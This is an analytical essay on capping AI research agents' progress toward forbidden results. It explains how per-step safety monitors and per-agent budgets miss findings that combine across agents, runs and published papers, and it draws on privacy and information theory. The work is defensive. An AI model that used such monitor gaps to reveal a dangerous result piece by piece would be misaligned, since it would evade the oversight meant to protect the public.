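# How Many Research AIs and the Public Literature Can Together Reach Forbidden Results

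## Limits on what research AIs may discover

A research AI is a software system that does research with little human supervision. It forms hypotheses, plans and carries out experiments or proofs, and writes up the results. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) defines an "AI scientist" in much the same way, and adds that it usually combines several agents, meaning AI models that use tools and act on their own over many steps.

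These systems already produce large amounts of theoretical work. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short statement of scope, a collection of papers and an instruction to keep making progress. The agents chose their own problems and within weeks had material for 45 papers in five areas of theory, including 22 complete drafts. The two researchers estimate that checking it all would take them months.

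Some research findings could do real damage. One proposal would let research AIs work on what they like but cap each one's total progress toward any result that someone has judged too dangerous to find. Such a cap might be enough for a researcher working alone with no access to published work. But a research AI works with other AIs and humans and reads the same papers as everyone else. Because so many others add to the same body of knowledge, it is far from clear that capping one agent would keep a result out of reach.

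### Why forbid a result at all

A forbidden result is a finding or method that an AI, a developer or a community has decided research should not produce. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, uses the older, related term "forbidden knowledge" for knowledge that people consider too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. He notes that people have forbidden some knowledge on religious grounds, and some because only unethical experiments would yield it. He focuses on knowledge whose availability would do harm, which is the kind relevant here. He also warns that no list of such knowledge holds for every period and culture.

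The standard reason for having such a list comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Science's methods for catching false findings, such as peer review and replication, don't help when a dangerous finding is true. Gusev and Bernal Neira make the same point about automated research. Reviewers check whether a result is correct, new and useful, but in some fields, they write, a result is "dangerous because it is correct". If agents both run the research and review it, nobody considers whether to produce the result unless someone adds a step for that.

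Several of Bostrom's distinctions matter for measuring progress toward a forbidden result. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as a blueprint, while an idea hazard is a general idea whose details a well-prepared reader can work out alone. Sometimes merely showing that something is possible makes it more likely that someone will repeat it, so even a short, vague finding can help others make substantial progress. Bostrom also describes development hazards, where general progress in a field leads to capabilities with bad consequences, and he points out that fields contribute to one another. Builders of artificial intelligence, for instance, may draw on neuroscience, probability theory and semiconductor physics. Much of the progress toward a dangerous result may therefore come from people who don't know they are contributing to it.

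Bostrom still does not recommend secrecy as a general policy. He thinks the best response to an information hazard is in many cases to carry on as though it did not exist, because the benefits of knowledge are so large and ignorance has its own dangers. He adds that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and that an adversary who discovers an attempt at concealment may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. That is a problem for any scheme that needs a written list of forbidden results. These are good reasons to keep the list short and to be careful about who sees it, but they do not show that it should be empty. Bostrom himself allows that some future advances could, if misused, cause harm on the scale of an existential catastrophe.

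### What a check on each step misses

Developers of research AIs mostly try to prevent dangerous results by checking what the AIs are about to do. Google's Co-Scientist, which proposes hypotheses for scientists to test, is typical. According to *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025), the system reviews each research goal for safety when a user enters it, then reviews each hypothesis even if the goal passed. Another agent summarizes the research directions and alerts the user if one looks unsafe. *SafeScientist* (2025) describes a research AI that refuses harmful requests, monitors prompts and the discussion among its agents, restricts their tool use, and puts the work through an ethical review.

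Checking each report separately can miss a forbidden result that several reports reveal together. Suppose a museum has promised a donor anonymity, so the donor's name is the forbidden result, and 1,024 people in the city could be that donor. A research AI working in the museum's archive reports that the donor lived north of the river, which rules out half of them. A week later it reports that the donor never married, which rules out half of those who remain. No report names anyone, so a reviewer who reads each one alone has no reason to stop it. After ten reports that each halve the list, only one name remains.

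Ordinary research can reach a forbidden result in the same way. Hagendorff distinguishes single inventions from series of small ones that "gradually produce forbidden knowledge", and gives the example of deepfakes, which are fabricated but convincing recordings of real people.

In *SciTrace*, Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for this failure in the SafeScientist system. They found 80 test tasks in which its monitor had approved every separate use of a tool, but a language model that judged the whole sequence called it unsafe. Their own checker, which reads each proposed action together with the earlier ones, caught 63 of the 80. It did worst in information science, where it caught 9 of 14, and they suspect that it misses patterns such as the gradual linking of one record to another, which is the museum's problem. The exact share deserves little weight, because the judge was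 GPT-4o, an older model whose scores agreed only moderately with human ones in some fields, and the research AI also ran on a model from 2024. But the test does show that a monitor can approve every step of a sequence that looks unsafe as a whole.

Reading the history helps, but SciTrace does not add up the risks it finds. It keeps what Swaminathan and colleagues call a cumulative risk state, which carries warnings from one stage of a project to the next. The state's level equals the most serious warning so far, raised one step when certain kinds of risk occur together. A long series of low-risk findings can therefore leave the level at low-risk. The state also covers only one run of one system, so if the museum's AI made each of its ten reports in a separate run, the state would start afresh ten times.

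### A running total

A knowledge budget is meant to close this gap. It is a cap on the total progress toward a forbidden result that an agent may contribute over all its work. If the agent's successive pieces of work bring progress of $c_1, c_2, \dots, c_n$, and the cap is $B$, the rule is

$$c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n \le B.$$

When the sum counts only one agent's own contributions, the cap is a per-agent budget. In the museum example, a budget of six halvings would let the AI cut the list from 1,024 people to 16. After that, it would have to withhold the next finding about the donor, however innocent that finding looked. The budget applies even if each report is harmless by itself and months pass between them.

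No developer appears to have published a knowledge budget for a research AI, and the idea is still a proposal. Developers currently rely on refusals, like those of Co-Scientist and SafeScientist, and on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. A threshold is based on what a model could do and is not a record of what it has already contributed, so a model that stays below the threshold could add small pieces to a forbidden result for as long as it runs. Refusals may also fail when a model has tools. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, warns that safety tests on a model in conversation are not valid evidence about the same model once it can browse, run code and use other tools.

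Parts of the proposal exist elsewhere. The closest formal precedent is *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024), which defines a limit on the total forbidden information a model may be expected to leak over a set number of interactions. *Hephaestus* (2026), a design for a research AI in computer security, calls for the system to reason about limits on dual-use work (work that can serve harmful ends as well as good ones) while it plans, and would judge such a system "at least as much by what it declines to ask" as by what it records. A knowledge budget also needs to apply during planning, because an AI that discovers afterward that it has exceeded the budget already has the finding.

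The bookkeeping is also easy when the quantity is easy to count. In *RSIGym* (2026), an environment where research agents generate data and train AI models, every service checks the agent's remaining budget before doing any work and records the amount used afterward. When the budget reaches zero, the agent can do nothing more that would draw on it, and even a training run in progress stops. However, this budget counts resources, which are a poor guide to knowledge, since a month of computing may lead nowhere and one small calculation may supply the missing idea.

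The museum example avoids this difficulty because halvings are a natural unit, but most of science has no comparable unit. Tomašev and colleagues face the same difficulty. They want to pay each contributor to a discovery in proportion to its share, but concede that calculating those shares exactly may not be feasible. A knowledge budget requires much the same figure before the discovery has happened.

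### The assumption inside a per-agent budget

Even if someone solved the measurement problem, a per-agent budget would still rest on the assumption that the agent's own total measures how close the world is to the result.

The assumption fails in the museum example. The AI stops with 16 candidates left. Then a newspaper prints an old photograph and a biographer publishes a letter, which together rule out 15 of the 16. The AI has kept to its budget, but anyone who reads all three sources can name the donor. If the newspaper and the biographer had published first, the AI would have started with 64 candidates instead of 1,024, and its six permitted halvings would have identified the donor. The same work by the same agent can therefore be harmless or decisive depending on what else has been published, which the agent's own total doesn't show.

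Two further terms make this precise. The shared knowledge stock is everything that researchers, human or AI, can read and build on at a given time. The remaining distance is the least further work needed to get from that stock to the forbidden result. Call the stock $K$. Let a route $r$ be any set of findings that together yield the forbidden result, and let $w(s)$ be the work that finding $s$ takes. The remaining distance is then

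$$d(K) = \min_{r} \sum_{s \in r,\; s \notin K} w(s).$$

For each possible route, the formula adds up the work for the findings that nobody has supplied yet, then selects the route with the smallest sum. It simplifies by treating the work for each finding as independent of the others, but it is good enough to show where the assumption goes wrong.

An agent's findings shorten the distance to a forbidden result only by adding to the combined stock of findings, where they count the same as anyone else's. The agent's own total therefore doesn't determine the distance. Because the distance is measured along the shortest remaining route, a paper that opens a shortcut can cut it sharply on a day when the agent does nothing. The agent may also use up its whole budget on a route that is longer than another one already half complete, in which case its total makes the danger look greater than it is.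 A per-agent budget can thus be too loose or too strict, and the agent cannot tell which from its own records.

Other AIs, human collaborators and published papers add to the stock, as does the agent itself. The first three all played a part in one of the best-known mathematical episodes of 2026, a harmless example that Gusev and Bernal Neira recount. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a method for showing that the equations of fluid flow can break down when an irregular outside force drives the fluid. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge spent about a year extending it to smooth forces with the help of AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI, and posted proofs for two related systems of equations. The next day, 8 September, OpenAI announced that about ten thousand of its own agents had taken 88 hours to produce a proof for the Navier–Stokes equations, the standard description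 of fluid flow, again with a smooth outside force. Independent mathematicians had not finished checking that proof when Gusev and Bernal Neira wrote.

Buckmaster says that OpenAI began its run after word of the pair's progress reached the company, while OpenAI says that its investigation ruled out any influence from his prompts to its agent. The dispute matters a great deal for credit, but for a knowledge budget it is enough that people, AIs and earlier papers were all closing in on the same theorem within weeks of one another. If the theorem had been a forbidden result, the total kept by any one person or AI would have been a poor guide to how close the others were.

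## How separate budgets add up to a forbidden result

Suppose a forbidden result lies 100 units of work away from the shared knowledge stock. Twelve research AIs work in the field, each with a budget of 10 units. Each contributes 8 units and stops there, and papers by outsiders contribute another 6. Together they have done

$$12 \times 8 + 6 = 102$$

units of work, which is enough to reach the result. Yet every AI has kept to its budget with 2 units to spare.

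To state the general condition, let $n$ agents each have a budget of $B$, let $E$ be the work that everyone else contributes, and let $d$ be the remaining distance at the start. The agents may use their budgets in full, so the budgets guarantee safety only if

$$nB + E < d.$$

In the example, the left side is 126, which is over 100. For the twelve AIs to be safe, each budget would have to fall below about 7.8 units.

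This count assumes that every unit goes to a different finding on the same route. If the agents repeat one another's work or split up among several routes, they remain further from the result than the total suggests. So if the condition is broken, the agents' budgets don't prevent them from reaching the result, but they may still fall short.

The condition is hard to meet when there are many agents. OpenAI's run on the Navier–Stokes equations used about ten thousand. With that many, each budget in the example would have to be below 0.0094 units, which would rule out almost any useful work in the field. An operator can also start more copies of an agent after the budgets are set, and each copy adds another budget. Outside papers are a bigger problem, because the budgets don't apply to them. If those papers contribute 100 units, they reach the result even when every AI has a budget of zero.

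*Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Asif and Amiri, 2026) studies a similar problem in privacy, where AI agents work in sequence and each passes its output to the next. Each agent holds some private data and has a budget for how much its output may reveal about them, and an adversary reads the last output. The paper proves an upper limit on the total leak in which an early agent's budget is doubled for every agent after it. Much the same proof steps in a different order give a tighter limit, the plain sum of the budgets. Even that sum grows with every agent added, so a budget that looks strict for one agent may allow a large total leak across five.

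They also ran such lines of agents on medical exam questions, using small language models. With two agents running on a Llama model, an adversary failed to infer the private data in 42% of cases. With five agents, it failed in only 21%, even though the fourth was assigned to remove private details and the fifth to check the output. The test shows that longer lines leak more, but because these agents had no budgets, it doesn't show how far a set of budgets would fall short.

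### Findings that reveal nothing alone

In the 100-unit example, each AI could at least see that it was making some progress toward the result. But two findings can together reveal a result even when neither reveals anything about it alone.

Suppose the museum's donor was one of two sisters, Anna and Beth, and each is equally likely. One AI finds from a letter that the donor was the elder sister, but it has no evidence of which sister was older, so the odds remain even. Another AI finds from a parish register that Anna was the elder. Its odds also remain even, because it has no evidence of whether the donor was the elder or the younger. Anyone who reads both findings knows that the donor was Anna.

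Let $X_1$ be 1 if the donor was the elder sister and 0 if the younger, and let $X_2$ be 1 if Anna was the elder and 0 if Beth was. If the two values match, the donor is Anna and their exclusive-or, $F = X_1 \oplus X_2$, is 0. If they differ, the donor is Beth and $F$ is 1.

Information theory measures what a finding reveals in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds, or one halving of the donor list. The mutual information $I(F; X)$ is the number of bits that $X$ reveals about $F$ on average. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then

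$$I(F; X_1) = 0, \qquad I(F; X_2) = 0, \qquad I(F; X_1, X_2) = 1.$$

*Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) gives exclusive-or as the standard example of synergistic information, which sources provide together but none provides alone.

A per-agent budget in bits cannot stop this, because each AI has revealed zero bits about the donor and would pass even with a budget of zero.

The same thing can happen with any number of findings. *Information Synergy Maximizes the Growth Rate of Heterogeneous Groups* (2023) extends the exclusive-or to a group whose members each hold one bit. The answer depends on whether the number of ones is odd or even. If there are 20 such findings, each set by a fair coin flip, a reader who has 19 of them still has only a 50% chance of guessing the answer.

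In these examples the reader needs every finding. In *How to Share a Secret* (1979), the cryptographer Adi Shamir showed how to divide a secret so that any large enough group of pieces reveals it and any smaller group reveals nothing. He starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys, whereas in Shamir's scheme each carries a single number.

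When any two pieces are to be enough, the scheme amounts to drawing a straight line. The secret is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis, and each piece is another point on the line. Someone with one point knows nothing about the crossing, since lines through that point cross the axis at every height. Two points fix the line. When the scheme requires $k$ pieces, the line becomes a curve,

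$$q(x) = D + a_1 x + a_2 x^2 + \dots + a_{k-1} x^{k-1},$$

where $D$ is the secret, the other coefficients are random, and the $i$-th person receives the value $q(i)$. It takes $k$ points to fix such a curve.

Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by it. With the prime 11, a secret of 7 and a slope of 3, the first two pieces are 10 and 2, because 13 leaves a remainder of 2. Someone who has only the 10 would find exactly one slope that fits each of the eleven possible secrets, so all eleven remain equally likely.

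If eleven research AIs each held one piece of such a secret and any six pieces were enough to reconstruct it, publishing five pieces would reveal nothing about it, but a sixth would reveal it completely. One AI withholding its piece would not protect the secret, because ten others would remain. At least six would have to withhold theirs.

Shamir designed his pieces to behave this way, and findings about the world will rarely divide so neatly. However, a company that uses his scheme and fears a leak can draw a new curve for the same secret and hand out new pieces, which don't combine with the old ones. Nobody can do that with published findings, which can still be combined for as long as they are true.

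*The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal, 2025) tests a more ordinary version of the problem. In one example, one AI agent can match customer numbers to names, another can match them to purchases, and a third holds insurance claims. An AI that questions all three learns that a customer called John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test. It can then infer that he is worried about his heart, which no single agent's data shows.

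The experiment used 119 scenarios, some with a sensitive answer and some with a harmless one. Agents that reasoned step by step before replying kept the sensitive answer from the questioner in 31% of cases when they ran on Qwen3-32B, 34% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 71% on GPT-5. Giving each agent a list of sensitive combinations and a record of past questions raised the rate to 92% on GPT-5 but not on Qwen3-32B, where it was 30%. The questioner had a correct plan from the start, so these figures show how much could leak to someone who already knows which pieces to collect.

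Stricter defenses, in which the agents also tried to work out what the questioner knew and wanted, worked better. They blocked 89% to 97% of the sensitive cases, but only 53% to 62% of the harmless ones still succeeded. That would seriously hamper research, where most of the job is combining other people's findings. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes that checks on single steps are less effective against this kind of disclosure than against any other.

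### What a finding costs

Two findings that provide no information separately can provide a full bit together, so adding their separate values gives the wrong total. The chain rule of information is the correct way to combine them.

Let $F$ be the forbidden result, treated as an unknown with several possible values. Let $K$ be the shared knowledge stock at the start, and let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be the findings that contributors add to it, in order. The vertical bar means "given". $H(F \mid K)$ is the uncertainty about $F$, in bits, of a reader who knows $K$. For 1,024 equally likely donors it is 10 bits. What a finding $X$ reveals to that reader is the average fall in uncertainty,

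$$I(F; X \mid K) = H(F \mid K) - H(F \mid X, K).$$

Now let the reader take in the findings one at a time. The uncertainty falls from $H(F \mid K)$ to $H(F \mid X_1, K)$, then to $H(F \mid X_1, X_2, K)$, and so on. The total fall is the sum of the separate falls, and each of those is the information in one finding for someone who has already read the earlier ones. Therefore

$$I(F; X_1, \dots, X_n \mid K) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(F; X_i \mid X_1, \dots, X_{i-1}, K).$$

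For the two sisters, the first term is 0 and the second is 1, whichever finding comes first. For the ten reports that each halved the donor list, every term is 1, so the total is 10.

Everything after the bar in the $i$-th term is the stock as it stood when the $i$-th finding arrived. So the amount of information a finding adds depends on what is already in the stock. The parish register entry gives no information about the donor while the letter is unknown, but it gives one bit once the letter is public.

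With two findings it is easy to see how far the separate values miss. The true total equals their sum plus a correction,

$$I(F; X_2 \mid X_1, K) - I(F; X_2 \mid K),$$

which is the change in the second finding's value once the first is known. The table gives four cases. The figures for the fourth, where a result holds only if two independent conditions, each with even odds, both hold, come from *Functional Information Decomposition* (2025).

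| Two findings | First alone | Second alone | Correction | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate halvings of a list | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The same halving, reported twice | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Exclusive-or (the two sisters) | 0 | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Two conditions that must both hold | 0.311 | 0.311 | +0.189 | 0.811 |

The sum of the separate values can thus be too high as well as too low. If two AIs independently report that the donor lived north of the river, a simple sum counts one halving twice. In one common case, each finding is a separate measurement of the result itself, with its own independent errors. Later measurements then partly repeat earlier ones, so the correction cannot be positive and the sum is never too low. Complementary findings are more dangerous because they are about different things, as the letter and the register were.

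Measuring how much each finding reveals, given what is already public, would solve the problem of the two sisters. Once the letter is public, the register entry reveals one bit, so an AI with a budget of zero must withhold it. But separate budgets can still add up. Ten AIs with budgets of one bit each could each halve the list of possible donors without exceeding their budgets, and together identify the donor. Preventing this also requires a cap on the total that all the AIs reveal.

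The amount an agent deducts from its budget is also only as accurate as its knowledge of the stock. If the two AIs finish on the same morning, neither has seen the other's finding, so both calculate a deduction of zero.

### Who pays for a joint result

The chain rule fixes the total information revealed, but how much is counted against each contributor's budget depends on the order in which they publish. Suppose a result needs three findings, and any two of them together reveal nothing about it. The first two contributors use none of their budgets, and the entire result is counted against the third. If another contributor had published last, the result would have been counted against that contributor instead, although all three findings were equally necessary. This rule also gives an agent a reason to publish early, while its finding would use none of its budget.

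Dividing responsibility by what would be missing without each contributor doesn't work either. Removing any one of the three would prevent the result, so each appears responsible for all of it, and the shares add up to 300%.

The usual remedy is the Shapley value, which, as Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, notes, Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". In practice this means going through every order in which the contributors could have arrived, noting what each adds on arrival, and taking the average:

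$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \bigl[ v(P_i \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i) \bigr].$$

Here $\phi_i$ is contributor $i$'s share, $P_i$ is the group that arrived before $i$ in a given order, $v$ is what a group achieves alone, and $n!$ is the number of possible orders. Three contributors can arrive in six orders, and each comes last in two of them, so each receives a third.

The methods also disagree when a result needs any two of three findings. *Information Decomposition Based on Cooperative Game Theory* (Ay, Polani and Virgo, 2019) works through such a case. If responsibility is assigned by order of arrival, the second contributor gets all of it and the third gets none. If it is assigned by what would be missing without each contributor, nobody is responsible, because the other two findings would have been enough. The Shapley value again gives each contributor a third. The paper adapts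 the Shapley value to give shares to groups of findings as well as single ones. In this case each of the three pairs receives a third of a bit. When all three findings are necessary, the group of three receives the whole bit.

Even methods built for this purpose can disagree about the same findings. For the two conditions that must both hold, Ay and colleagues assign about 0.406 bits to each finding and none to the pair jointly, while *Functional Information Decomposition* assigns 0.311 bits to each and the remaining 0.189 to the pair.

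Weitze (2025), in *Causal Attribution Bounds*, argues that such disagreements have no unique solution. He considers two causes that act in sequence, such as two advertisements that lead to a sale. A defensible division must give each cause the effect it has by itself, but it may split the joint effect in any proportion. He therefore recommends reporting the smallest and largest share that each cause could receive. In the case of the two sisters, neither finding has an effect by itself, so each finding's share could be anything from nothing to the whole bit.

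Weitze rules out some methods, including "last-touch" attribution, the marketing practice of crediting whichever advertisement the customer saw last, even if it had no effect. The chain rule gives an irrelevant last paper a share of zero, so it differs from last-touch attribution, though the two may look alike. Dividing by order of arrival and using the Shapley value are both among the defensible divisions.

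Which method to use depends on the purpose. Weitze advises people who face a decision to work it out directly where they can, without first dividing up the credit. Under a knowledge budget, the decision is whether to release the next finding, so the right figure is the amount counted against the budget at the moment of release, even if it looks unfair. When two of three necessary findings are public, only the third contributor can still keep the result out of reach. Under an equal split, three agents with budgets of half a bit each would use only a third of a bit each, so all three would publish and the result would be out.

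An equal split also requires knowing which findings the result needs, and the result may already be public by the time anyone is sure. The split makes more sense for dividing credit or blame afterward.

### Where the model is too simple

Bits are a poor measure of research progress in fields such as mathematics. A theorem follows from its axioms, so a reader who knows the axioms and has unlimited computing power already knows the theorem. If the stock contains the axioms, the formulas above assign zero uncertainty to every provable theorem, and a proof that took years counts as zero bits of progress.

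*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses this as one of several apparent paradoxes of standard information theory. Another example is AlphaZero, a program that learned to play games at a superhuman level from the rules alone, yet learned almost nothing by the standard count. The standard total also stays the same regardless of the order in which information arrives, but the order can matter to a reader with limited computing power, because some functions are easy to compute and very hard to reverse. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) makes the related point that scientific data may contain far more than a researcher with limited computing power can extract.

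Finzi and colleagues propose a different measure, epiplexity, for the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. It depends on the observer, so the same finding could have higher epiplexity for one AI than for another. That is more realistic, but a knowledge budget still lacks a unit, because epiplexity measures how much structure an observer learns, not whether that structure is useful for a particular task, such as reaching a particular forbidden result.

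The argument can do without bits, because the remaining distance $d(K)$ counts work instead. Let $K_0$ be the stock at the start and $K_i$ the stock after the $i$-th finding. Then

$$d(K_0) - d(K_n) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[ d(K_{i-1}) - d(K_i) \bigr],$$

since all the terms in between cancel. As with the chain rule, the price of each finding depends on what was in the stock before it.

Findings can also be complementary when contributions are measured in units of work. Suppose a result can be reached by one route that needs 100 units, or by a separate route that needs three findings of 60 units each, 180 in total. An AI that supplies one of the three findings cuts the longer route to 120 units. The other route is still shorter, so the remaining distance is still 100 units and the AI appears to have contributed nothing. If three AIs each supply a different finding and compare it only with the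 original stock, each will reach that conclusion, yet together they complete the route. If each finding is instead compared with the stock at the time it arrives, including the earlier findings, the three reduce the remaining distance by 0, 40 and 60 units.

Whether the condition $nB + E < d$ is safe therefore depends on what the budget units count. It is safe if they count all work done on any route, because every route needs at least $d$, but not if they count only how far each agent alone has shortened the distance.

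If the twelve AIs from the first example split evenly among three separate routes of 100 units, they would complete only 32 units on each, and the outside papers could raise any one route to at most 38. But withholding one finding protects less when another route doesn't need it. Shamir describes a company where signing a check takes three pieces of a secret. The president holds three pieces, each vice-president two and every other executive one. The president can sign alone, a vice-president needs one colleague, and three ordinary executives can sign together. Blocking one of these combinations would leave the others available.

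Attempts can also fail, and if a result needs twelve findings, each with a 90% chance of success, all twelve succeed only 28% of the time. Extra agents can make up for failures. If fifteen agents each try to supply one finding and any twelve are enough, the chance rises to 94%. That figure holds only if the attempts fail independently, and agents running on the same model may well get stuck in the same place.

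Someone also has to notice that the findings can be combined. Patil and colleagues gave their questioner a plan, but nobody gives one to a research community. Working out which findings to combine can be a large part of the work, so the remaining distance to a forbidden result has to include it.

There is some evidence that disclosures don't always build up over time. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) followed AI agents for up to 20 turns and recorded when they first disclosed each protected value. About 62% of first disclosures came between the first and third turns, and later turns added little. But the agents could disclose each of these values whole, which isn't possible with a result that nobody has found yet.

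Separate budgets still don't limit the total, and how much a finding reveals still depends on what others have published. The sudden jump from knowing nothing to knowing everything is less realistic, since it requires exactly even odds or deliberately designed pieces. Many real findings are probably more like the two conditions that must both hold, where each reveals a little and together they reveal more than the sum of the two. In that case, a per-agent budget gives some protection, but less than it appears to. Two agents with budgets of 0.35 bits each can reveal 0.311 bits each but 0.811 bits together, which exceeds their combined budget of 0.70 bits.

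## What the published literature already supplies

Most of the shared knowledge stock existed before any research AI started work, and readers also know things that nobody has published. A per-agent budget doesn't include either kind of knowledge. Data privacy researchers faced the same problem when they tried to publish statistics without exposing the people in the data, and they proved that no rule about the statistics alone can solve it.

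### How a harmless release can reveal a secret

Privacy researchers use "auxiliary information" to mean what a reader already knows from other sources and can combine with a new disclosure. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius suggested that access to a database should not let anyone learn something about a person that they could not have learned without it. This standard did not account for auxiliary information, and Dwork (2006) showed in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet it in general.

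Her example supposes that people regard their exact height as a secret. A database gives the average height of women of each nationality, and someone already knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little about Gross's height, but if the database gives the Lithuanian average as 66 inches, that person learns that she is 64 inches tall. The database need not contain any record of her, so she could not have protected herself by staying out of it.

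The general theorem covers any release that tells readers something they could not have predicted. For every such release, under some technical conditions, there is a piece of auxiliary information that is nearly useless alone but reveals a secret when a reader combines it with the release. The proof shows how to build one. Let the secret be a string of bits $y$, and suppose the release contains enough unpredictable information to produce a random-looking string $r$ of the same length. Someone who knows the data gives the reader

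$$z = y \oplus r.$$

Without the release, $r$ could be almost anything, so $z$ reveals almost nothing about $y$. A reader who has the release can work out $r$ and recover the secret $y$ by computing $z \oplus r$. This is the case of the two sisters on a larger scale, where the release corresponds to the letter and $z$ to the parish register. Adding noise to the release does not prevent the recovery if the release remains accurate enough to be useful, because the proof includes a method for correcting small errors.

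Encryption can keep secrets from an eavesdropper because only the intended recipient has the key. Dwork points out that with a database, the user and the adversary are the same person. Published research is in the same position, since anyone who can learn from a paper can also combine it with whatever else they know.

Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, give a fuller proof of the theorem but concede that it shows only one, "arguably contrived" adversary, who receives a hint from someone who knows the secret. Someone who knew a forbidden result could simply reveal it. The theorem therefore doesn't show that dangerous combinations are common, though it does rule out a guarantee that an agent's useful output will be safe whatever its readers know.

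The chain rule covers only what is already in the stock. An agent can't measure a finding against a company's private files or a paper that will appear next year.

### What differential privacy promises instead

Dwork's solution was to promise less. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what a database releases. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two databases that differ in at most one record, and let $M$ be a release method that includes some randomness. The method is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible releases,

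$$\Pr[M(D_1) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D_2) \in S].$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is about 1.105, so including a person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely. If an insurer consults the database before deciding whether to cover Gross, her chance of a refusal is nearly the same whether or not her record is in it.

The usual way to achieve this is to add random noise. Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain disease. One record can change that count by at most 1, so Dwork's method requires noise with a typical size of $1/\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the published count is off by 10 on average. An error of that size hardly matters in a count of 50,000, but it hides whether any particular patient was counted.

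Differential privacy does not stop a release from revealing a secret. Dwork says that a "bad disclosure can still occur", and promises only that a person's own data will not be the cause. A differentially private database can still publish a good estimate of the average Lithuanian height, and anyone who knows how Gross's height compares with that average can then estimate her height. Protection is also weaker for groups. The records of $c$ people together can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of up to $e^{\varepsilon c}$, which is about 148 for 50 people and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Dwork accepts this because the purpose of the database is to reveal facts about large groups.

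The narrower promise has the advantage of holding whatever the reader already knows. Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy*, express it in terms of what a reader would believe after seeing a release with and without one person's record. The probability that the reader assigns to any claim about the data differs between the two cases by at most $e^{\varepsilon} - 1$, or about 0.105 when $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

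### Several publishers who each follow the rules

Most other methods of anonymizing data lack this property and can fail when several organizations publish data about the same people. A common method, k-anonymity, requires each person in a published table to share details such as age and location with at least $k - 1$ others.

Ganta and colleagues imagine two hospitals in the same city that each publish such a table. Alice's employer knows her age and postal area, and knows that she recently visited both hospitals. Four records in one table and six in the other match her. Each group contains several diagnoses, but only AIDS appears in both, so the employer learns that she has AIDS. Both hospitals followed the rule, and the employer could not have learned her diagnosis from either table alone.

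They then tested how often this happens, using two census databases called Adult, with 30,162 people, and IPUMS, with 70,187. From each they drew two samples that had 5,000 people in common, and anonymized each sample separately. The secret was each person's occupation. When every group had at least five members, comparing the two releases revealed the exact occupation of about 12% of the shared people in Adult and about 60% in IPUMS. The comparison narrowed the occupation to four possibilities or fewer for more than 60% in Adult and about 95% in IPUMS.

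Larger groups reduced the exposure, and further releases increased it when the groups were small. Two stricter rules, which also require some variety of secrets within each group, still allowed considerable exposure. In one test on IPUMS, they also made the data much less precise by raising the average group from 45 people to about 450 under one rule and nearly 1,300 under the other.

The exposure rates may be somewhat too high, because Ganta and colleagues assumed that an attacker can always tell which group a person belongs to. For one anonymization method, a simple guess was right only about 70% of the time. They also note that the inventors of these methods did not design them to withstand independent releases. But the methods still share the weakness of a per-agent budget, which is that they don't account for what someone can learn by combining releases.

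Differential privacy avoids this without requiring the hospitals to coordinate. Each adds noise to its own release, and the limit on what that release reveals about Alice's record holds whatever the other hospital has published. The protection weakens over many releases because the amounts they can reveal add up. An equivalent for research would still be very useful, because each AI could track what its own papers reveal without following everyone else's.

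### Why research lacks this remedy

Adding noise to hospital statistics protects patients because readers want the totals and don't need the individual records. Readers of research want the finding itself, so if an AI blurs a measurement enough to prevent misuse, honest researchers can't use it either. Random errors would also make a proof invalid.

Differential privacy also protects a different kind of secret, since it hides facts about individual records and deliberately lets general facts through. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Census Bureau, argue in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) that general conclusions from statistics should not count as breaches of confidentiality, because agencies publish data so that people can draw them. They recognize that such conclusions can still do harm. A forbidden result in science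 will usually be a general fact, such as how a material behaves under pressure, so a release could satisfy differential privacy and still reveal the result in full.

Jarmin and colleagues also note that data which give accurate answers to an unlimited number of analyses do not protect the original records, since a reader could reconstruct them from the answers. A research community that may study anything and publish accurate results is in a similar position. It may take a long time to reach a particular result, but nothing in its method prevents it from doing so.

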